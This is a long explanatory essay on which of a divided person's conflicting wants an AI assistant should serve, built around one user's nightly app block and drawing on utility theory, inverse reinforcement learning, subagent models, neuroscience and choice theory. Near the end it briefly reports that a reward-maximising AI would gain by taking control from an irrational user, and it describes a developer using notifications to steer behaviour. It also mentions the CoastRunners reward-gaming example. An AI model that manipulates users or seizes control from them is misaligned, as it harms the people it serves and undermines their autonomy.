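# Which part of a divided person an AI should serve

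## What it means to serve a person who wants conflicting things

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably on the values or wishes of the people they serve. Many people want conflicting things, but much of this work assumes that a person's wants, once learned, determine what the system should do. Someone may want to smoke and also want to quit, or draw up a budget in January and resent it by March. Telling an AI to do what she wants is then an incomplete instruction, because her wants call for opposite acts. How the AI should treat her is partly a technical question and partly an old philosophical one, and the literature on it draws on economics, voting theory, neurology and psychiatry as well as machine learning.

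Suppose that early one evening Ana asks her AI assistant to block a video app on her phone after 11 pm. At 11.30 pm she tells it to lift the block. She is sober, she knows what time it is, the phone is hers, and nobody is pressuring her.

### Several readings of one request

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that people often confuse when they talk about an AI doing what someone wants: the person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, preferences if rational and informed, interests, and values. Ana has conflicting versions of nearly all of them.

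She has given two instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of rules for its models, ranks instructions by where they come from. Among instructions of equal rank, explicit ones beat implicit ones and later ones beat earlier ones, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 edition. By that rule alone, she gets the app back. Her intentions are harder to rank by time, because her earlier request was about this very moment. A block that lifts when she asks for the app at 11.30 adds nothing to her own resolve. Her behaviour reveals preferences both for setting blocks and for lifting them. More information might not change what she wants, since she already knows that she will be tired tomorrow. Gabriel notes, following Hume, that a rational and well-informed person can still have ends that harm her.

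Her interests don't clearly settle the question. Sleep is surely among them, but the accounts of well-being that Gabriel describes count autonomy as well as health. He uses "values" to mean what a person or her society believes the assistant morally ought to do. Her values presumably include respect for her decisions, but she has made two that conflict.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude models to weigh together a user's immediate desires, her final goals, the background standards she would not think to mention, her autonomy and her long-term wellbeing. The models should look for the most plausible interpretation and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. This is sensible guidance for most requests. For Ana, though, immediate desire and autonomy seem to favour lifting the block, while her final goal (if it is still a night's sleep) favours keeping it. Asking her may not help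 much, because she will be answering at 11.30, when she wants the block lifted.

### Preferences, utility and reward

To build a machine that acts on what people want, researchers have to represent those wants in some form. Economists define a preference as a ranking, so Ana prefers sleep to another hour of video if she ranks sleep higher. A utility function represents the ranking by giving every outcome a score, with preferred outcomes scoring higher. For Ana, sleep might score 2 and video 1. Scores of 200 and 1 would represent the same preference, because so far only the order matters.

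The gaps between the scores start to matter when she has to choose between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences over gambles obey a few consistency axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value (the average score, weighted by probability) is always higher for the gamble she prefers. One axiom requires that she can compare any two options, and another that her rankings do not run in a circle.

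Ana's ranking at six requires u(sleep) > u(video), and her ranking at 11.30 requires u(video) > u(sleep), so no single utility function can represent both, even without considering gambles. A theorist can fix this by using a separate function for each time, but the assistant still has no indication of which one to serve.

A reward function is a related idea in machine learning. It gives scores to states and actions, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total score over time. An engineer usually writes the function, and can write it badly. Gabriel recalls an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled for points and never finished the race. When the aim is to serve a person, the engineer would like the scores to match what the person cares about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call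 the family of views that rests on this hope "preferentist" and describe it as the dominant practice in the field.

### How a machine learns what someone wants

An engineer can leave the reward function blank and have software fill it in from the person's choices. This is inverse reinforcement learning: given behaviour, find the rewards that the behaviour would maximise. Because people are erratic, the software usually assumes that they choose well only on average. The standard assumption, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

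P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect consistency.

If we record Ana's evening as two choices between sleep and video, one for each, and fix β above zero, the best-fitting difference in utility is zero. The fitted model describes Ana as indifferent between watching and sleeping, which is badly wrong because she wants both.

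Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, formally model how indifference can be confused with inner conflict. They represent a person who must say how an automated decision rule should behave as having several preference orderings, each with its own utility function and each carrying authority. A choice between a runaway trolley hitting an old sandwich and hitting a plastic bag produces indifference, because no ordering strongly favors either option. A choice between it hitting the person's mother and hitting a thousand strangers produces conflict, because two orderings strongly favor opposite options. If the person has to pick an option in both cases, the recorded answers look alike. In their simulations, forced answers reduced the learning software's accuracy a lot on some measures and a little on others, and letting the simulated person report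 indecision considerably cut the number of questions needed. It is less certain that real people would report indecision as helpfully.

Statements are another source of evidence about what a person wants. People can instruct, compare, explain and complain, and in doing so give reasons that a tap on a screen does not. But their answers can also depend on how a question is worded. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of experiments that found this effect. In the best known, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the matching death rate. Ana may well give different answers to "Shall I keep the block so that you can sleep?" and "Do you want your app back?", though both are fair questions.

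Developers also train models on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, software fits a reward function to their judgements, and further training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that every stage of current alignment training uses human judgements, which are biased and sensitive to context. Ana might well give the assistant a thumbs-up at 11.31 and a thumbs-down at seven the next morning for the same act.

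### A simple model of a divided person

Each of these methods takes in Ana's output and looks for one source behind it. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, start from the other end with a toy model in which the person has three elements:

- a set of parts, p₁ to pₙ, with different goals, motivations or preferences;
- a world model, meaning a picture of how things stand, which all the parts share;
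- an aggregation rule, Σ, which turns what the parts want into action, given the world model W.

In symbols, action = Σ(p₁, …, pₙ; W). A part is any component of a mind that we can usefully describe as having wants. Some parts may count as agents and others may not.

Suppose Ana has a sleep part that gives 5 points to a night's rest and none to the app, and a video part that gives 4 points to the app and none to rest. Suppose also that her aggregation rule is a weighted sum. Early in the evening the sleep part has a weight of 0.6 and the video part 0.4, so rest wins by 3.0 to 1.6 and she asks for the block. By 11.30 the weights have shifted to 0.3 and 0.7, so the app wins by 2.8 to 1.5 and she asks for the block to be removed. The numbers are invented, and psychologists would argue about what moves the weights, but the example shows how Ana can make two opposite requests in one evening without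 learning anything new or changing what either part wants. In this model, "what Ana wants" could therefore mean either the parts' wants or the output of the rule. This ambiguity is the basis of Kulveit and Hadshar's analysis of what an AI could align with.

The model also helps to tell inner conflict apart from things that resemble it. One of these is ignorance, which is a fault in the world model. If Ana lifts the block because she thinks tomorrow is a holiday, the assistant can tell her that tomorrow is an ordinary Thursday, and the disagreement disappears. Sometimes the assistant is the one missing information. Ana may want the block only on work nights and have forgotten to say so, which the assistant can find out by asking.

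If Ana has taken a job on the night shift and no longer cares about sleeping at eleven, she has changed her mind, and the assistant should drop her old request. Kanwal and Tran separate two claims that people easily confuse. The first is that preferences are layered, so urges, practical goals, commitments and values coexist and can conflict. The second is that preferences are dynamic, so all of these layers change over time. Kanwal and Tran discuss present bias (the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate) under both headings, which makes Ana's case hard to classify. Her reversal at 11.30 could look like a standing conflict or like a preference that shifts as the moment approaches. What she does next is better evidence. If she sets the block again the following evening and lifts it again that night, she never stopped wanting to sleep at eleven.

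If Ana's partner had set the block, the assistant would be dealing with two people. It could ask each of them, each would have some claim to be heard, and the familiar tools for disagreements between people would apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one of these tools, a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Ranking the parties doesn't help when both requests come from Ana. The part of her that wants to sleep and the part that wants to watch videos also can't separate in the morning, so whichever loses has to live with what the other did.

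Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested five language models on 541 cases in which stored memories of a user conflict and the user's question leaves out the information needed to resolve the conflict. The models did fairly well when the preference depended on an unstated context, averaging about 14.8 points out of 20. They did worst when the user had adopted a habit, dropped it and tried again, averaging 10.8 from one judge and 10.1 from the other. In these cases they recounted the history accurately, scoring about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the record, but then gave advice as though the user had stopped wavering. They scored about 1 or lower for matching confidence to the evidence and about 0.7 for asking a useful question.

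The figures are rough because the users were invented, the judges were language models, and the models tested ranged from Claude Sonnet 5 to the older GPT-4o. The scoring also penalises firm answers by design, which puts any rule such as "the latest memory wins" at a disadvantage. Still, the weakness the study found is the one that matters for Ana. When the researchers had models choose a type of action before replying, the models tended to choose reversible trials in cases where the user wavered. For Ana, that might mean lifting the block for twenty minutes and then asking again.

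### What the model leaves open

The three-element picture is a convenience, and some people reject it. Sotala's encyclopedia entry on "subagents" (another word for parts) allows parts to differ in their beliefs as well as their goals, which conflicts with the assumption of a shared world model. He adds that one may think of them as passive sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more basic objection. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no common scale for weighing those values. Such a person can have gaps in her preferences without having parts that disagree with her, and a theorist can represent the gaps with ranges or lists of utilities instead of single numbers.

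In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth described an agent that will not trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. He treated this agent as a committee of parts and saw nothing irrational in it. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he wrote that he had been wrong, because incomplete preferences do commit an agent to a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that is never better than some available alternative and is worse in at least one case. His retraction is about how a flawless reasoner would behave. Ana is not one, so it hardly counts against describing her as several parts, though it does weaken the idea that an agent can be a committee and still be fully rational.

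One can also describe Ana as a single agent whose tastes vary with the hour. That fits her evening about as well as dividing her into parts does, but it does not tell the assistant which of her requests to honour at 11.30. Anyone who does divide her into parts must answer three questions. What are the parts, and what evidence would support one division over another? Does any part have the authority to speak for her? If none does, how could their separate wants be combined into a single decision about the app?

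## What counts as a part of a person

Philosophers, economists, neuroscientists and therapists have all divided people into parts, but they mean different things by the word. A part may be a faculty such as reason, the person during one stretch of time, a learning circuit in the brain, or something close to a small person with memories. The difference matters for Ana's assistant, which could in principle negotiate with the part of her that wants the video app if that part is like a small person, but not if it is a habit.

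### When a part is an agent

An agent needs an outcome that it favours, some information about how things stand, and a way of choosing among actions by their likely results. Experimenters can test for the last of these by changing the situation so that the usual action no longer brings a wanted outcome, then seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose Ana leaves her phone in the kitchen. If at 11.30 she opens the same videos on her laptop, something in her is pursuing the videos by any available means. If her hand only goes to the empty spot on the bedside table, that is a habit, which is a process rather than an agent. A set of beliefs does even less, because it has no effect until some other system uses it.

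Kaj Sotala, who developed his subagent model in a series of posts that began in 2019, accepts a much looser definition, under which even a thermostat is an agent. Nearly every account below describes agents by that definition, so the stricter definition is more useful for telling the accounts apart.

### Reason against appetite, and now against later

In the *Republic*, Plato considers a man who is thirsty but refuses to drink. He assumes that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time and in the same respect, so whatever draws the man to the water must differ from whatever holds him back. He calls these appetite and reason, and adds spirit, the source of anger and pride, because people can be furious with their own appetites. The argument establishes that people have opposed tendencies, but not that those tendencies are agents. Reason calculates, so it qualifies as an agent. Appetite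 is harder to classify, since Plato sometimes describes it as a bare craving for drink and sometimes as a lover of money, and loving money takes some planning. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* distinguishes the self as a persona that emerges from mental processes from the self as a substrate that underlies them. Conflicting processes could still produce one persona.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as made of much simpler parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In a passage that Sotala quotes in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Minsky is trying to work while sleepy, and imagines that a rival called Professor Challenger is about to solve the same problem. Anger keeps him awake. Minsky explains that his agency for Work could not switch off Sleep directly, so it used a fantasy to rouse Anger. He adds that evolution would have selected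 against direct control, because an animal that could turn off sleep or hunger at will would soon wear itself out. Work looks very much like an agent here, because it finds an indirect means to its end. But the story doesn't settle whether Work found the trick or whether Minsky did, as a whole person who wanted to stay awake.

Economists have mostly divided people by time. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), treated a person as something like a firm with an owner and employees. A far-sighted planner cares about lifetime well-being, while a series of doers, each lasting one period, care only about their own period. The doers do the spending, and the planner can only change their incentives or restrict their options, as a pension scheme does. The planner is clearly an agent, and the doers are at best very simple ones. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine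 gave the idea a stricter form in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), in which a patient long-run self can override short-run selves at a cost. They also showed that the model reduces to a single person's optimisation problem with a cost of self-control, so the selves can be removed from the equations without changing the predictions.

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, does without a planner. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001) he started from experiments in which animals and people discounted delayed rewards along a hyperbola:

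V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D the delay, and k a measure of impatience. Suppose the videos at 11.30 pm are worth 3 to Ana, a rested morning at 7.30 am is worth 8, and k is 0.25 per hour. At 6 pm the videos are 5.5 hours away, so their present value is 3/2.375, about 1.3. The morning is 13.5 hours away, so its present value is 8/4.375, about 1.8, and she asks for the block. At 11.30 pm the videos are worth their full 3 and the morning is worth only 8/3, about 2.7, so she wants the app. If she discounted exponentially, by the same percentage for each hour of delay, her preference would never reverse, because waiting would change both values in the same proportion.

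Ainslie treats Ana at six and Ana at 11.30 as successive selves with different interests, who bargain like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by letting the other down, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does). Giving in tonight makes tomorrow's self more likely to give in too. Each self can plan, so each is an agent. But each is also the whole of Ana at one time, with everything she knows, so this division doesn't identify a part within her that the assistant could deal with. One formula with one value of k was also enough to produce both of her choices.

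### Three ways of valuing an action

Researchers who study learning divide the mind by how it assigns value to actions. Antonio Rangel, Colin Camerer and Read Montague, in *A framework for studying the neurobiology of value-based decision making* (2008), distinguished Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed systems. The Pavlovian system ties inborn responses, such as approaching food, to cues. Wayne Hershberger (1986) showed how rigid this system can be by giving chicks a food cup that retreated at twice their speed when they ran toward it and came closer when they ran away. The chicks kept chasing the cup. The habitual system repeats actions that have been rewarded before, and the goal-directed system works out what an action will lead to and how much that is worth now.

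Christopher Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. When tested, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Habit had taken over in the second group. Only the goal-directed system, which guided the first group, passes the test for an agent. Peter Redgrave and colleagues (2010), whose review Sotala quotes at length, listed other conditions that favour habit, including predictable tasks and stress. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain gives control to whichever system's predictions are less uncertain at the time.

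It has been harder to separate the two systems in people. Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave volunteers a two-stage gambling task, in which each first choice usually led to one pair of options but led to the other pair three times in ten. Suppose a first choice leads to its less likely pair and the volunteer wins. Someone who repeats whatever won will make the same first choice again, while someone with a map of the task will switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning option. The volunteers did some of both. When Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) ran the task with better instructions, the habit-like pattern almost disappeared. They argued that many earlier volunteers had misunderstood the task and planned with a wrong map. If so, what looked like two systems was one system with a false belief.

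### Separate systems for now and later

*Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues, 2004) reported that the brain has one system for immediate rewards and another for delayed ones, which would give Thaler and Shefrin's division a physical basis. The researchers scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later, worth $5 to $40. The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, and several connected areas were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex responded whatever the delay. When these were relatively more active, people tended to choose the later reward.

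Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) designed a study to distinguish a brain system for immediate rewards from one for value in general. Ten people chose repeatedly between $20 now and a larger sum after a delay of between six hours and 180 days. Because the immediate sum never changed, differences in brain activity between trials had to come from the delayed one. Kable and Glimcher worked out each person's discount curve from their choices and compared it with the scans. In the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, activity rose and fell with the value that the person's curve gave the delayed money. A purely impatient system would have discounted the money more steeply than the person did. The finding also offers a simpler explanation of the 2004 result, which is that these regions track value and people value a reward more if they can have it today.

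Later work supports Kable and Glimcher on value but allows for some division. McClure's group found its original pattern again in 2007, when it offered juice and water to thirsty volunteers. Kable and Glimcher (2010) found that activity in the disputed regions reflected value relative to the soonest available reward, not whether an immediate reward was on offer. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left prefrontal cortex. Volunteers then took immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change, nor did their choices between two delayed rewards.

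The results are best explained by a shared signal of value and a separable mechanism for resisting immediate temptation. That mechanism isn't a planner, since nothing in the results shows that it has wants of its own. But the early samples were very small, and a scan averages over many neurons. In animals, some dopamine neurons respond most to cues for food and others to cues for fluids, alongside a general signal of value, so the brain may divide some of its valuing by need even if it doesn't divide it by time.

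### A part for every need

Researchers can test in simulation whether dividing the work by need is a good design. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a small grid world with four resources in different places. The agent had four internal levels, comparable to hunger or thirst, which fell steadily unless it stood near the right resource, and it had to keep all four at a set point for 30,000 steps. One version was a single network that learned from one combined score. The other had a separate network for each level, rewarded only for that level. It added up the four networks' estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

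The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no such period. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one level at a value the networks had not encountered before. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. These comparisons used 50 trained copies of each design. The group's larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), also found that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew.

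Dulberg and colleagues attribute the gain in exploration to conflicts between the modules. While the hunger network controls movement, the thirst network learns about places where it would never have gone. Each module is an agent by the strict standard, with its own target and predictions of what a move will do. Each also learns as though it would make every later move itself, a mistake that Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had pointed out in such learners in 2003. The modules therefore differ in their predictions as well as their targets, and a shared world model would not describe them. The results suggest a reason evolution might favor modular minds, but they are little evidence of whether human brains have this design. They also depend on a toy world where the four needs never affect each other.

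Jan Kulveit had proposed a similar division of people in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). He drew on predictive processing, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its own inputs and acts to make the predictions come true. In his account, a subprogram tracks a variable, predicts a desirable state for it and signals an error when reality falls short. The variable can be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status. Kulveit offered this as a best guess and warned that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. He wanted parts of intermediate complexity, because he found Minsky's agents too simple, with some comparable to logic gates, and psychologists' subpersonalities too much like whole people.

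A hunger tracker has a favoured state and some information, but it falls short of an agent because it only raises an alarm and leaves the choice of action to the rest of the mind. A status tracker might qualify, since it has to model what other people think. Kulveit suggested that utility functions describe such subsystems better than they describe whole people. He also argued that beliefs and motivations are hardly separable in this kind of mind, so someone who strongly expects to fail may act in ways that bring failure about. These claims are in tension, because a utility function is supposed to represent wants separately from beliefs. Psychologists could still test his model's prediction that people should be fairly consistent when one subsystem is in charge, as when they exchange stocks for money, and much less so when they trade money against free time or friendship.

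### Inner characters and the global workspace

Internal Family Systems (IFS) is the school of psychotherapy whose parts are most like people. Its founder, Richard Schwartz, told Kseib (2021), in *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, that the mind naturally has sub-personalities and that trauma only forces them into harmful roles. Exiles hold painful memories, managers arrange life to keep those memories buried, and firefighters suppress the pain when it breaks through. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* describes sessions in which clients are supposed to discover their parts by looking inward, not make them up. One part might turn out to be a snake named Sabby, who has been protecting the client from heartbreak and can refuse a bargain. A part that can do this is an agent by any definition, but the evidence that parts can do it comes largely from what clients report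 to therapists who expect to hear about parts.

Sotala found IFS implausible until he used it, and then tried to derive something like it from ordinary mechanisms. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) he designs an imaginary robot that must avoid disasters. A fear model learns which situations have come before harm. A manager learns which actions would set off the fear model and blocks them, and a firefighter takes over if the fear model is set off anyway. These subagents put thoughts and intentions into a global workspace, a limited store that many brain systems can read and that roughly corresponds to consciousness. At each step the system picks one item at random, with probability proportional to its votes. An intention that stays in the workspace for several steps becomes an action.

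Suppose that at 11.30 the app has 70% of Ana's votes and sleep has 30%, and that an action needs to win three steps in a row. In any run of three steps, she opens the app with probability 0.7³, about 34%, and puts the phone down with probability 0.3³, about 3%. The other 63% of the time she does neither and sits with the phone in her hand. A simple weighted sum always picks a winner, so it does not predict this kind of inaction, which is common in real conflicts.

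Sotala's subagents can also form alliances. In one example, a robot can cook, daydream or poke a hot stove. Its safety subagent has no reason to prefer cooking to daydreaming, but cooking already has another subagent's votes, so the safety subagent learns to vote for cooking because that prevents the poking more reliably. New parts can also develop to handle problems that earlier ones cause. In another example, Eric learned as a child to agree to everything. As an adult he promises too much, so he starts to avoid people, and when that is not enough he develops an exhaustion that excuses him from his promises. Sotala links the voting to a hypothesis about the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. According to the hypothesis, brain systems submit bids for actions and the leading bid suppresses its rivals. He took the robot to show that an IFS-like mind could exist, and he noted that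 IFS had conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence behind it.

### One system with changing wants

A sceptic can attribute everything in these models to one system that wants different things in different circumstances. In the firefighter's case, some memories hurt, anything that keeps them out of mind brings relief, and relief strengthens whatever produced it, whether that is drinking, denial or perfectionism. This explanation uses triggers and reinforcement and needs no inner characters. An old objection to inner characters is that they leave wanting unexplained, since they have wants themselves. Some critics add anecdotal evidence from practice that a harsh inner voice can lose its force when the client imagines the same words in a squeaky tone. This would be odd if the voice were an agent bent on criticising, but not if it is a triggered memory.

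The dispute is partly about words, but it also concerns how people can change. If the brain builds a separate part for each old injury, each part might learn a new job. If it has a few general responses, such as punishing or placating, and only learns when to use them, people could retrain the triggers but not remove the responses.

Sotala concedes that many of his cases would fit a single agent with conflicting beliefs, and that a purely mechanical description would make the same predictions. His *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (2022) describes parts as "clusters of beliefs and emotions and values" that become active at different times, following partly innate and partly learned rules. His example is a client with a "confuser" part that confuses them whenever they think about something unpleasant. He thinks confusion probably once happened to relieve some discomfort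 and the brain learned to repeat it, and he does not believe that anything in the brain is trying to confuse the client. He still thinks that a part can preserve a sort of snapshot of the mind at the age when it learned the behavior, and that in therapy it helps to treat parts as if they were subminds.

He still thinks it can be useful to describe a person's parts as agents, and he compares them to the members of a parliament. We can treat a parliament as a single agent, but knowing how its members make deals helps us predict its votes. In the same way, describing parts as agents is useful when they adjust to one another, but adds little when they only take turns. In Ana's case only one side clearly adjusts. At six she predicts what she will want at 11.30 and sets a block against it. If she only asks for the app at 11.30, a change in the strength of her wants is enough to explain it. If she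 started hiding a second phone in the afternoon, before she felt the urge, the case for a second planner would be much stronger.

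## Why behaviour does not fix what the parts are

Suppose the assistant has a year of records. At about six on most evenings, Ana asks it to block the app, and at about 11.30 she asks for the app back. Her brother and an old friend both know this, but they explain it differently.

Ana's brother thinks she wants to sleep. On his account, she makes a sensible plan at six and gives in to an impulse at 11.30. He thinks the assistant should refuse to lift the block, or at least make her wait. Her friend thinks Ana spends her days doing things for other people and that an hour of videos is the only rest she gets. The friend believes the rule about being asleep by eleven came from Ana's mother, and that Ana still obeys it at six because she would feel ashamed not to. By 11.30 she needs rest so much that she resists the rule. The friend thinks the assistant should lift the block and ask Ana why she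 keeps setting it.

Each account is a decomposition, meaning a description of Ana's behaviour as the product of hidden components. Both predict that she will set the block and then lift it. If they give the same probability to everything she does, an assistant that starts out 60% confident in the brother's account and 40% in the friend's will still be at 60 and 40 after a thousand nights. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could separate those two theories, but this does no harm because both predict the same orbits. The assistant, however, has to act on one of its accounts of Ana, and they recommend opposite things.

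Evidence on which the two accounts differ may not settle which is right, because an account can be amended to fit it. If Ana stops setting the block on holiday, her friend will feel vindicated, but her brother can reply that nobody needs an early night on holiday. With that addition, his account fits again. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how far such amendments can go.

### How many orderings a person needs

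Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many preference orderings it takes to explain someone's choices. Suppose we know what a person would pick from every menu drawn from N options. A single ordering explains her choices if she always picks the available option that ranks highest. This requires independence of irrelevant alternatives: whatever she picks from a large menu, she also picks from any smaller menu that contains it. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner who breaks this rule. He orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two orderings explain his choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

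Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 orderings are always enough. Suppose Ana can sleep, read or watch videos, and that she picks videos when all three are available. Take something she did not pick from the full menu, say reading, and rank it second in both of these orderings:

- sleep > reading > videos
- videos > reading > sleep

Whatever she picks from any smaller menu, one of these orderings explains it. The ordering that starts with videos explains why she reads when she could have slept, and the ordering that starts with sleep explains why she reads when she could have watched videos. With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice. Six of them fit a single ordering, and two orderings are enough for the other 18. With N options, N − 1 orderings are always enough, but as N grows, the share of patterns that fewer orderings can explain shrinks towards zero.

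An observer who can add orderings freely can therefore explain anyone's choices. Kalai and colleagues suggest using the fewest orderings possible and taking that number as a guide to how good the explanation is. But the number need not match the number of parts in the person. The diner may have a single aim and take frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen can cook a steak. If someone always orders the second-cheapest wine, explaining his choices takes five orderings for a list of 32 bottles, though he may just distrust the cheapest one. If a voter always picks the middle candidate from any odd number, explaining his choices takes between 41 and 91 orderings when there are 100 candidates. The natural explanation is that he is balancing two opposed considerations.

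The method uses no information about what the options are, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so it goes wrong on the wine drinker. It goes wrong on the voter because a single ordering determines each choice, so parts can take turns but never compromise. It also assumes that a person always picks the same thing from the same menu, which Ana doesn't do. If a theorist includes the hour in the description of each option, one ordering is enough to explain her choices, and she is again a single agent whose tastes vary with the time.

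Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied models in which the parts, or selves, can compromise because an aggregation rule combines their utility functions. The rule has to respond to what is on the menu, because a sum with fixed weights is itself a single utility function and could never violate independence. They found that even if a theorist states her rule exactly, someone's behaviour typically can't prove her wrong unless she also limits the number of selves. The number of violations of independence that her rule is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves she allows. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they added a condition on how the rule responds when utilities are rescaled, and showed that explaining each violation then generally takes at most five selves.

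These results cover only aggregation rules with certain simple properties, and a theorist can avoid them by fixing the number of selves in advance. The theory then rules out some behaviour, but it still doesn't identify the parts. For example, economists have studied a model in which a person uses one ranking to shorten the menu and another to choose from what remains. Some patterns of choice would refute the model, but when it fits, several pairs of rankings usually fit equally well. Ana's brother and her friend agree that she has two parts, but they disagree about what the parts want and which of them is in the way.

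### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked a similar question about software that infers rewards from behaviour. They describe a person with two components. Her reward function R gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1. Her planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a complete list of what she does in every state. Skill, bias and weakness of will all belong to the planner. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her longer would add nothing.

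Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that outputs π for every reward function. We can do the same with parts in the three-element model from Kulveit and Hadshar, by giving Ana any parts with any wants and adding an aggregation rule that ignores them and outputs whatever she does.

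Armstrong and Mindermann show in Lemma 6 that three pairs like this can be built from any policy, so they are not rare oddities. A version of Ana's evening with only two states shows how. At six she can set the block or skip it, and at 11.30 she can lift it or keep it. Her policy is to set it and then lift it.

The indifferent pair gives every action a score of zero and uses the planner that always outputs Ana's policy. On this account she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. The greedy pair gives a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest score available, so she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets. The anti-greedy pair gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the lowest score, so she unfailingly does what she least wants. We can write the accounts from her brother and her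 friend in the same form:

| Account | Set / skip at 6 pm | Lift / keep at 11.30 pm | Planner | Best help at 11.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Always outputs Ana's policy | Makes no difference |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the highest score | Lift |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lowest score | Keep |
| Brother | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Highest at six, lowest at 11.30 | Keep |
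| Friend | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Lowest at six, highest at 11.30 | Lift |

All five pairs produce the same two actions. Few people would take the first three seriously, but sensible people say things like the last two about each other.

Her brother's account and her friend's are also mirror images. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a pair (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Reversing the sign of every score in the brother's account and adding 1 gives the friend's scores, and adding 1 doesn't change which action is best. Their planners are reversed too. The brother thinks Ana gets what she wants at six and fails at 11.30, and the friend thinks the opposite.

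Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure how bad a wrong guess could be. Regret is the gap between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the chosen policy earns. Using a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that see a corrupted reward signal, they show that for any policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible. Suppose the assistant must either lift or keep the block and, for all it knows, one option is worth 1 to Ana and the other −1. If it commits to either, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever option she prefers, and no other policy has a better worst case. But the bound is for the worst reward function, so it doesn't imply that an assistant with some idea of what people are like would do this badly.

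The choice of decomposition also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose the assistant's developer finds that a cheerful notification at 11.15 makes Ana much more likely to ask for the app. If we take Ana to be rational in every situation, she wants the app when she gets a notification, and the developer has served her. Another decomposition fits the same behaviour but gives her one steady set of wants, which the notification has led her to act against. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function as putting them in situations where their behaviour scores poorly on that function. They admit that this definition has no natural zero point, so an AI that merely declines to make Ana more rational also counts as overriding her. They also note that an AI maximising an irrational person's reward would gain by taking control away from that person.

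### Why simplicity does not settle it

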